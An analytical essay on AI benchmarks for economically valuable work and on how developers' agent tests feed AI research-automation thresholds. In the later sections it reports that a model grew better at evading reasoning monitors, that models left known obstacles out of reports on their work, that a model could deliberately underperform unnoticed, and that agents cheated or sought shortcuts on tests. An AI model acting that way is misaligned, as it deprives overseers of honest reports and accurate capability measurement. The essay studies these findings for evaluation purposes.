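### GDPval-AA and its ratings

Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks itself, giving every model one attempt per task and the same harness, Stirrup. In February 2026, it used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge instead of paying experts for an hour per comparison. A panel of judges has since replaced it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

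Automated grading is much cheaper than using human experts, and probably good enough to separate a strong model from a weak one. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI still recommends using human experts. Random grading mistakes do little harm over hundreds of comparisons, but a grader that consistently prefers a certain style would favour the models that write in it.

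The result is an Elo rating, which is meaningful only when compared with another model's rating. Under the standard chess formula, a model rated d points higher than another should win a share of their comparisons equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). In version 2.1, Artificial Analysis fixed the rating of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1866. The 266-point gap means it should win about 82% of its comparisons with the DeepSeek model. Its rating has a margin of 26 points either way, which puts the win rate between 80% and 84%.

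The gaps near the top of the list are too small to matter. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is ten points behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which corresponds to losing 51.4% of comparisons between the two. A headline could truthfully put Anthropic first even though the models are practically tied.

Ratings from different versions of the benchmark shouldn't be compared directly. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, a software vendor's blog post, takes a rating of 1932 for Fable 5 from Anthropic's June table, apparently on a scale earlier than version 2. Anthropic's September card gives Fable 5.1 a rating of 1853 on version 2. On version 2.1, Fable 5.1 has 1767 at maximum effort and the newer Fable 5.2 has 1830, which is 63 points higher. Someone who collected the figures from successive announcements would get 1932, 1853 and 1830, and conclude that Anthropic's models were getting worse at office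 work.

The change of scale also removed the comparison between models and people, because the ratings are now anchored to a DeepSeek model. Version 2 anchored them to the work of human professionals, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*. OpenAI's original GDPval test does compare models with people, but OpenAI left it out of its launch post for GPT-6 Astra.

### The Remote Labor Index

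The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that clients had already paid for. The projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork, each with at least 2,000 hours of work and $23,000 in earnings there. Clients had paid an average of $600 per project, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. The reported hours may be biased, but they fit well with what the freelancers earned. The freelancers received about $41 for handing over the brief, input files and finished work from an old project.

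Most projects involve design, video, audio or 3D models, because judges have to be able to assess the result by looking or listening. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. For another, a freelancer spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Very few of the projects resemble the reports and spreadsheets in GDPval.

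Human judges, three per project in the original study, decide whether the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Their instructions are to think like "a reasonable client". The score, which the developers call the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. The acceptance test is strict in one way, since a real client might accept something a little worse than the freelancer's work, particularly at a much lower price. It is also lenient, because the judges see the files in a web viewer and never have to edit them or send them to a factory.

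The best score on the index was 2.5% when it came out in October 2025 and later reached 4.17%. Fable 5 raised it to 16.1% on July 1, 2026. These figures come from DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news item that also mentions large improvements in jewellery design, 2D animation and architectural drawings. The next big jump came with Fable 5.2 in November. The results table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, includes rival models' scores on this index and on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work.

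| Model | Remote Labor Index | AA-Briefcase, criteria met | AA-Briefcase, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 52.0% | 1569 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Not given | 61.8% | 1611 |

The index percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240. Fable 5.2 passed 99, Opus 5.5 passed 51, Astra 50 and Fable 5.1 43. Opus 5.5's half-point lead over Astra is therefore a single project, and a different judge on one set of drawings could have erased it. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 is much too large for that, since the standard error of its score is about three points.

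The reason the score more than doubled in two months is less clear. Fable 5.2 is much better at reading charts than Fable 5.1, scoring 73.4% against 44.8% on a test without tools, and better vision should help with visual work. But Astra scores 71.0% on the same test and only half of Fable 5.2's score on the index, so better vision can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects and making videos, which is similar to the work the freelancers did.

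Changes to the harness might account for part of the progress since 2025. In the first round of tests, models had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. Photoshop does not run on the testers' Linux desktop, so models had to use weaker free programs. In another version of the harness, models had to generate video with Google's Veo 3, and a model could lose because Veo garbled the text in a clip. Even after the testers installed more software and allowed much more time, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%. Most of the rise since then probably comes from better models, unless the testers changed the harness again.

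Anthropic's table marks Fable 5.2's score as a high-effort result. The table's other scores are at the highest available effort unless noted otherwise, so Fable 5.2 might score higher with more reasoning. The table has no column for the time limit, the software or the judges, and a note under it refers readers to the system card for the methodology.

A client who gave all 240 projects to Fable 5.2 would get work as good as the freelancer's on about 99 of them, but would have to inspect all 240 to find out which. In October 2025, the client would have gotten work that good on only six.

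### Counting criteria or finished tasks

Hiring experts for every comparison is expensive, so many newer benchmarks use a language model to check each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer must contain. Mercor's APEX-Agents works this way. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, such as working out from a client's files whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. About 90% of the tasks call for a text answer, which is easier to check against a list than a video. The shorter tasks are not necessarily worth less, because two hours of a senior lawyer's time can cost more than the average $600 freelance project.

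A rubric can be scored by the average share of criteria that a model meets or by the share of tasks on which it meets all of them. These scores differ widely on the Legal Agent Benchmark, which the legal software company Harvey developed. According to figures that a Hacker News commenter quoted from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the model met 92.0% of criteria on average but met every criterion on only 16.91% of tasks.

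Both numbers can be right, because a long checklist turns a high average into a low pass rate. Suppose a task has 21 criteria and the model has an independent 92% chance of meeting each. Its chance of meeting all 21 is 0.92^21, or about 17%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the hardest tasks, leaving more of the other tasks free of mistakes, so the average task probably has more than 21 criteria. A company can choose which number to report depending on whether it wants to impress or alarm its readers.

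The pass rate is closer to what a client needs, since a lawyer can't use a contract that is only nine tenths complete. But it treats every criterion as essential. A memo that omits one minor citation and a memo that applies the wrong country's law both fail, although a lawyer could fix the first in five minutes and would have to throw away the second. The average score gives both memos nearly full marks, which is too lenient on the second. If a card reported both scores and the usual number of criteria per task, readers could see how far a typical failure is from a usable document.

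Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the legal benchmark, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law and three judges for each document. In version 1.1, a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. Without this rule, the rubric might not penalise an invented court case, because it lists what a document should contain.

Readers also depend on the developer to describe the grading correctly. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the Fable 5 card's description of the design test BenchCAD. The card had described a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests for the published scores.

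On AA-Briefcase, scoring work against a rubric can rank models differently from comparing the same work directly. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes it as a private benchmark of long office tasks, in which models have to produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Fable 5.2 meets about five percentage points more of the criteria than Opus 5.5 but is 15 Elo points behind it, which means that Opus 5.5 should win about 52% of direct comparisons. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon meets slightly more of the criteria than Opus 5.5 but is 189 Elo points behind it, so judges should prefer Opus 5.5 about three times out of four.

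This is probably because judges in a direct comparison notice things the rubric leaves out, such as clear writing and a tidy layout. Some of that is superficial, but a manager who has to present the slides will care about it. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 over the more expensive Fable 5.2 for most everyday knowledge work, which fits the Elo ratings better than the rubric scores. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting both measures, because its new model ranks second on Elo.

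### What a high score would show

Brand and Burnham expect scores on these benchmarks to rise as AI becomes more useful in practice, but they do not expect a perfect score to mean that a model could take over a profession. In all three benchmarks they reviewed, the model gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result, and nobody answers its questions or changes the brief halfway through. The benchmarks therefore don't test whether a model can find out what a boss actually wants, which takes up much of an employee's week.

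GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also give the model unusually complete instructions, with everything it needs and hardly anything else. Models did worse on GDPval tasks when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. APEX-Agents is more realistic in this respect because its folders contain duplicate files, half-finished work and documents about other clients. But APEX-Agents also used language models to make the tasks harder, so the mix of tasks may no longer resemble a banker's normal week.

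Live web access makes GDPval scores from different years not quite comparable, even with the same tasks and graders. More than half of the tasks involve research, and about 5% assume a date that has passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, as if that period were still to come. A model tested in 2026 can look up what happened, which makes the task easier for it than it was for the expert. By February, two of the public tasks had also lost a web page they relied on.

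The review also cautions that little is known about how the experts in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index make their comparisons, including whether they judge as a paying customer would or prefer the document that looks better. Neither benchmark tests whether a customer would come back.

The review's scores are out of date, especially the 4% on the Remote Labor Index, but its main argument doesn't depend on them. Brand and Burnham compare a future with saturated economic benchmarks to what had recently happened in programming, where agents did more of the execution and people spent more time planning, delegating and checking. On this view, a high score means that a job changes and the worker keeps the parts the benchmark leaves out.

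That argument is stronger for GDPval than for the Remote Labor Index. A lawyer's job consists of many tasks, meetings and responsibilities, and GDPval covers only a few of the tasks. A freelancer who sells animations on Upwork sells whole projects, which are also the unit the index uses. Brand and Burnham note that a clean brief with little background is fairly normal in freelance work. If a model can do 41% of such projects as well as the person who did them, clients have an obvious reason to try it first. The freelancer still has an advantage in talking to the client and making revisions, which the index does not measure.

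### Jobs, productivity and adoption

Model cards report economically valuable work as test scores. The six tests under "Real-world professional tasks" in the Fable 5.1 card measure the quality of finished work, and none measures jobs, productivity or adoption. Anthropic makes one judgement about labour, on whether a model could substitute for its own researchers and engineers, but this concerns a single unusual employer. Despite its name, Artificial Analysis's "Economics Index" tests a model's knowledge of economics and its handling of quantitative problems, not its effect on the economy.

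Launch posts offer anecdotes instead. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and designed three working electronic devices. On its product page, Anthropic adds that Fable 5.2 builds financial reports that could take a week. These claims may well be true, and completing an otherwise infeasible migration is worth more than a few points on a benchmark. But Anthropic picked the examples, and readers can't tell how many similar attempts failed.

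OpenAI also used GDPval to estimate savings, and reported that its models completed the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts. OpenAI states in the same paragraph that these figures cover only the model's running time and the API price, not the human work of checking the output and fitting it into a business.

Having to check a model's work greatly reduces how much it speeds up a professional. Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours, checking the model's attempt takes one hour, and the professional starts again from scratch if the attempt isn't good enough. One hour is a reasonable guess, since GDPval's graders needed slightly more than that per comparison. With Opus 4.1's success rate of 47.6%, the average task takes 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours, which is 1.5 times as fast as working alone. With a success rate of 74%, it takes 2.8 hours, which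 is 2.5 times as fast. Even a model that always succeeded would only make the professional seven times as fast, because each attempt would still take an hour to check.

Patwardhan and colleagues made a more careful version of this calculation, in which the expert can ask the model for several attempts before giving up. They found that models could save time and money in the situations analysed. They had no cost estimates for Claude, Gemini or Grok, so the analysis can't help a buyer choose between companies. A developer could put a calculation like this in a card, with its own success rates and measured checking times, and it would be much more useful to an employer than a factor of 100.

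Evidence about actual use appears in separate publications. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work people are doing. Patwardhan and colleagues used such studies when they designed GDPval, so that it would also cover kinds of work where few people had started to use AI. They cite the Index's 2025 report on uneven adoption across regions and businesses, and a study by Ronnie Chatterji and colleagues of how people use ChatGPT.

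Each usage report covers one company's customers, and the company decides what to publish. The reports also record what people asked for, not what happened afterwards. If an analyst drafts a report with Claude, the conversation doesn't show whether the report was any good, whether the analyst finished work earlier, or whether the employer hired one fewer analyst. Only employers' records and national statistics can show the effect on hiring, and they take much longer to become available.

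This delay is the main argument against expecting a card to cover economic impact. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. They call adoption rates, usage patterns and GDP growth "lagging indicators". On release day, a new model has had no customers beyond a few testers. Any prediction in the card about its effect on employment would be a guess, made by a company with a commercial interest in the model.

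The rapid succession of models makes economic impact even harder to measure. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after about two months, too soon for any survey of employers to have isolated the model's effect. Most companies that use Claude will also have switched between several models within a year. It makes more sense to measure the impact of a developer's whole range of models over a longer period, which requires a regular report rather than a model card.

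But the lag is also why early evidence would be useful. OpenAI justified GDPval on the grounds that a test of ability can show which kinds of work are exposed before most employers have adopted the technology. A government that waits for employment statistics may learn that a profession is shrinking only after many of its members have lost their jobs. Developers already publish similarly uncertain judgements about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, without waiting for an attack to confirm them.

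The comparison with weapons works only up to a point. A developer can withhold a model that is too dangerous or add safeguards, so a judgement before release leads to a decision. No company has a threshold for withholding a model because it is too good at making animations. But the argument does justify asking for more than a benchmark average. On release day, a developer knows which kinds of projects its model passed, how long people took to check the work and what each acceptable result cost, including the failed attempts. It also has usage data for the model's predecessor. The developer could put all of this in a card without forecasting anything, and a freelance animator would learn far more from it than from the 41.3% figure.

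## How agent results feed decisions about AI research automation

AI companies do have thresholds for one kind of professional work, their own research. A model that could do most of that research would shorten the time to its successor, perhaps so much that people could not test each model properly before the next one arrived. It would also work on the code and data that produce the next model, where a mistake or deliberate sabotage could spread. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic assesses sabotage separately, as a question of model behavior. The research automation thresholds concern speed and ability, and companies use agent tests as part of the evidence.

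### The thresholds

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can carry out AI research without people. Evidence of this could be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that speed.

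OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework called for halting development at the Critical capability level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But reaching Critical does not always prevent a launch, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was at that level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a broader threshold. As Anthropic describes it in the Opus 5 card, a model crosses it by fully automating, or otherwise dramatically accelerating, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. These fields include AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. For AI research, Anthropic asks whether it has seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it can attribute to AI. It also asks whether the model is close to substituting for its research scientists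 and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". Anthropic answered no to both questions for Opus 5, so the model stayed below the threshold.

OpenAI's High threshold is easier to reach than Anthropic's. A good assistant for every researcher would not necessarily double the pace of the whole company, and it would not replace senior staff. OpenAI could therefore rate a model High while Anthropic places an equally capable model below its threshold, without either company making a mistake.

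Google treats acceleration and automation of AI research as separate levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the acceleration level if its use has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro placed the model below both levels. Google relied on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems that METR developed and gave to human experts, and compared the model's score with an alert threshold that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. Outsiders can run RE-Bench, which makes Google's evidence easier to check than Anthropic's. But the experts had about eight hours per problem, so even an excellent score would be weak evidence of how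 a model would perform on a research project that lasts for months.

### Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5

In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rates the model's AI research ability "at or slightly above" that of Claude Mythos 5.1. Three weeks earlier, it had judged Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers and found that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. In July, it had described Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5. Comparing each model with the last one saves a lot of testing, and Anthropic says it may skip the most laborious investigations for models that do not advance the frontier. But small differences add up over several releases, so the company also needs evidence that does not depend on its earlier judgments.

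Suites of automated tasks used to provide some of the evidence for decisions about AI research automation. They work well as long as models fail them, because a model that can't do a short engineering job surely can't run a research programme. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.6 card that the model had saturated most of the tests for its threshold at the time. By July, the task-based tests took up about a page of the Opus 5 card, after Anthropic's general reasoning, its capability index and its internal measures of acceleration.

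An experiment in the same card's biology chapter shows how a short test can mislead. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project by itself. The goal was to design 30 proteins that bind to a muscle-regulating protein called GDF-8 but not to its near-identical relative GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 got two attempts. In one, it stopped trying to distinguish the two targets and submitted 17 unranked designs. In the other, it submitted nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours.

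Anthropic blames unproductive self-checking. Opus 5 built elaborate procedures to verify results it did not yet have, then spent hours debugging them. It also spent too much effort on marginal code changes. Three runs are too few to measure how often this happens, and the final model may be better. Still, a research manager would recognise the problem, and a test with a two-hour limit is unlikely to reveal it.

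### The capability index

The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score as 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The method fits all these numbers to the known scores at once. Models tested on different benchmarks can then share a scale, and the series can continue after an old benchmark saturates.

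The trade publication Research & Development World gives AECI values from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview, which came out in April, scored 158.3. Anthropic calculated these values from a small subset, presumably of 11 benchmarks, so a difference of one or two points may mean little.

The threshold concerns the rate of improvement. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6 and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above the line, within the error bars.

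Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview and did not advance the frontier, so its results are weak evidence about whether progress at the frontier had accelerated. One model far above the trend line does not prove a lasting change either, since a larger training run or a single good idea could have put it there.

If the rate of progress doubled, the index would rise by 27.2 points a year. After three months, the newest models would be only 3.4 points above the old trend line, a smaller gap than Mythos Preview produced in a single release. Anthropic would probably need half a year of data to distinguish a sustained doubling from one model that happened to score well, and by then the accelerated research would already have produced several new models.

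A model's score on the index also reflects the research that went into the model, not the research that people will do with it. When METR tested Opus 5.5, it asked separately whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic during the model's development, and whether using the finished model would do so now. The slope of scores across released models can help answer only the first question.

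### Measuring a twofold acceleration

Even a clear change in slope would not show its cause, because Anthropic could be progressing faster after buying more chips or hiring more people. The company therefore looks for an acceleration attributable to AI, and needs internal measures as well as the index.

Doubling the overall pace is much harder than doubling someone's coding speed. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Suppose that writing and fixing code takes 40% of a project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project becomes only 1.56 times as fast, because people still have to wait for training runs, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast.

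Anthropic also surveyed 16 employees for the Opus 4.6 card. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. They thought it struggled to manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities and to understand the organisation's priorities when making trade-offs. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

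The wide range suggests that respondents had different jobs or different ideas of productivity. The unanimous answer is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, up to about 17% of similar employees could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The respondents were also judging their employer's product shortly before its release.

Anthropic has since changed the question. In February it asked about replacing an entry-level researcher, and by July it emphasized relatively senior ones. A good argument for the change is that an AI that can only do a junior's work still depends on someone to direct it and is less likely to set off runaway progress. But because the question changed, a series of "not crossed" verdicts does not show that models have stayed equally far from a fixed threshold.

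In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give a reliable answer for Opus 5. Anthropic's later emphasis on the pace of progress addresses part of this problem, because a company can check its pace against records, while an opinion about whether a model could replace a colleague is harder to check.

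### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI relies more on tasks. In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, it uses a suite of five tests that it introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had dropped Monorepo-Bench because models were saturating it, and OPQA because some of its problems proved unsolvable under test conditions.

| Test | What the model does | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds and fixes bugs from real OpenAI experiments | Share of 41 bugs solved |
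| KernelGen 1P | Writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed against a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Speeds up the training of a small language model | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improves a small untuned model in five hours | Share of the gap to a tuned reference model closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Enters 72 machine-learning competitions | Percentile rank among strong reference solutions |

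The debugging test most closely resembles a researcher's daily work. Each bug took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve. In some tasks, the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour in an earlier experiment without any hint of what to look for. OpenAI chose debugging partly because it expects progress there to be an early sign of broader research ability.

Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs, which OpenAI says was below its indicative threshold for High. With so few tasks, solving three more bugs would have raised the score to 85%, and the standard error is about six points. If the threshold is near Astra's score, chance could easily put a model on either side of it, so it makes sense for OpenAI to call the threshold indicative and look at other evidence.

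The best human solution to NanoGPT scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. A score of 100% is impossible because training would have to take no time. OpenAI reports that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautions that tuning a small model on one graphics processor does not show that an agent could design and run a full-scale training project.

The ceiling on PostTrainBench Lite scores matters more for this threshold. Suppose the untuned model gets 20% on a mathematics test and the reference version gets 70%. An agent that raises the untuned model to 60% scores 0.8, while one that raises it to either 70% or 90% scores 1. The test can therefore show that an agent has caught up with the reference, but not that it has done much better. Evidence of the latter would be more relevant to concerns about superhuman research.

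OpenAI uses a language model to check each PostTrainBench attempt for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives cheating attempts a score of zero. The number of cheating attempts would also be useful information, because a research assistant that cheats when it can is a poor choice for unsupervised work.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

In July, OpenAI rated none of its three GPT-5.6 models High for AI self-improvement, and in September it did not rate GPT-6 Astra High either. On November 17, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, but not the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it is "deploying externally". Based on that wording, OpenAI could already have had an unreleased model at High.

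OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the evaluations that the company used to assess High in a separate section from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results counted towards the verdict. This layout is clearer than the one in September, when OpenAI put all five tests under one heading and its text related only the debugging score to the High threshold.

The new card also includes an OpenAI version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the OECI, which Mowshowitz discusses right after the self-improvement results. Like Anthropic's index, it can track general ability across model generations, but it can't show whether researchers get more done, because a model could gain several points from better mathematics and still be frustrating to work with.

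An outside test gives some idea of the difference between the two Astras. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 research tasks that Scale AI assembled with about 60 AI researchers. GPT-6 Astra scores 24.9 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 29.7, where 0 is a working baseline and 100 is the theoretical best. That is a solid gain for eleven weeks, but it doesn't suggest a sudden change in kind. GPT-6.2 Astra was the model that crossed the threshold, but a gradual improvement can be enough to cross one.

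OpenAI did not announce any delay to the release because of the new rating. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models and strengthened its internal security against malicious people and against models acting without authorisation. The card adds a section on how AI self-improvement could lead to harm, alongside those on biology and cybersecurity, which were the only two subjects in the equivalent chapter in September.

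It is hard to tell how much of this the High rating caused. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity had already led OpenAI to encrypt the model's saved versions, monitor every use of tools and alert people who could stop a job. Astra models also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and OpenAI paused work that did not comply. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical for cybersecurity, so it would have needed strong protections anyway. Sol received many of the same safeguards despite its lower rating.

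Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting that the model is at High instead of dodging the question. He sees some value in the extra monitoring and alignment checks but doubts they would be enough if it mattered most. The card contains some evidence for his doubt. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is a serious fault in a research assistant because the next experiment may depend on the report.

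Another problem is that a score shows the limit of what a model can do only if the model is trying. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and in September OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. That finding came from adversarial tests of the monitors, so it is not evidence that the model hides its research ability on its own initiative. Deliberate underperformance is less of a concern for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated High anyway, than for any future model that OpenAI places just below Critical.

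### Evidence that outsiders cannot rerun

Outsiders can't repeat the tests that matter most. KernelGen needs OpenAI's hardware, and the debugging test needs code from OpenAI's private experiments. Anthropic's estimate of its own pace depends on records that only Anthropic has. Both companies choose the threshold, run the tests and decide what the results mean, even though finding that they have crossed it can be expensive and cause delays.

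AI developers use unpublished tasks partly because public tests tend to be short and well defined, so models saturate them quickly. OpenAI says it wanted realistic, end-to-end tasks that newer models could attempt. Keeping tasks unpublished also keeps the answers out of training data. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it has high confidence that the model had not seen the biology tasks before because they were unpublished. The same argument applies to a task based on a bug from an internal experiment.

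Anthropic also argues that automated biology tests can miss what happens in laboratories, and that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most out of a model. If the same is true of AI research, a company learns more from months of daily use than from another benchmark. The threshold also concerns Anthropic's own research, and no outside test can measure whether that research has doubled in speed.

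Anthropic also considers it less important to determine exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place, and may then discuss the question in less detail. This is a sensible way to run a company, since the safeguards are what protect people. But it gives readers less evidence about the model just when it may have become more capable, and they have to trust the company's judgement that the safeguards are good enough.

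None of these reasons prevents a company from publishing more about its internal evidence. Anthropic could publish the survey questions and the spread of answers for every model, and say in advance what change in the index it would count as a doubling. OpenAI could state how many bugs a model must solve to qualify as High. Outsiders still couldn't rerun the tests, but they could see whether a company had changed its standard after the result came in.

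RSI Bench shows how much of the problem outsiders can study. Each agent gets up to 12 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or the equivalent on several. It can run as many experiments as time allows, then submits a method that the testers score on hidden data. Before accepting a task, the testers let agents try to break the grading, then fix any weakness this exposes. Every model makes three attempts at each task, and an attempt that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

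No model averaged above 6.2 on the pre-training tasks, which cover the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Agents did better at infrastructure and at later stages of training. They often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that AI systems can't yet drive their own improvement. Owen (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

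That conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's High rating, because an assistant can be very useful to a researcher without being able to replace one. It also fits Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5, which scores between 25 and 26. But the scale has no human baseline, so a score of 29.7 could be better or worse than a good researcher would manage with the same 12 hours of computing. The benchmark also can't measure what happens when thousands of agents work alongside a company's staff on its own code. METR examined that question further in an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

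## What outside evaluators do and what the card prints of it

METR worked on that assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An evaluation for a model card, such as METR's ten-day test of Claude Opus 5.5, is much smaller. The terms of the agreement limit what an outside evaluator can learn and what the public can read, so METR states them in a note at the top of most of its recent reports.

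### Access, payment and control of the text

A developer usually gives the evaluator API access to the model for a limited time before release. METR (2026) had fairly generous access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It could use both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer refusals. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. An evaluator who sees only the answers may not notice that a model has cheated. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its Codex harness and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project.

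Some evaluators test several versions of the same model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested two early checkpoints of Sol and the railfree version, all without the usual biological content filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the results of the strongest configurations, such as 53.5% on a virology test. The best-performing version is the right one for judging danger, but customers might get much less from the released product.

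METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The tokens and the prospect of future access are still valuable to METR. The same page lists 15 of METR's model evaluation reports, 12 of which it produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so METR needed no permission.

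The two American companies also handle METR's text differently. Anthropic prints METR's own summary in its card, after Anthropic has had a chance to edit it. OpenAI writes its own summary and links to METR's report, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve.

| METR's work | What METR had | Developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning, questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve it |
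| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days with visible reasoning, benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Anthropic could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Ten business days, five tasks | Same as for Mythos 5.1 |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks, about 15 interviews, internal company data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

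### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most often quoted outside result, and it depends on a statistical fit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR collects the data. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the task's length. For tasks without a reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality checks.

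These professionals start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

METR then chooses a harness for the model on a small set of practice tasks and runs it six times on each of the real ones, about 1,000 runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and people review the flagged runs. The rest is curve fitting. In a technical post on the method, METR gives the predicted chance of success on a task as

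p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

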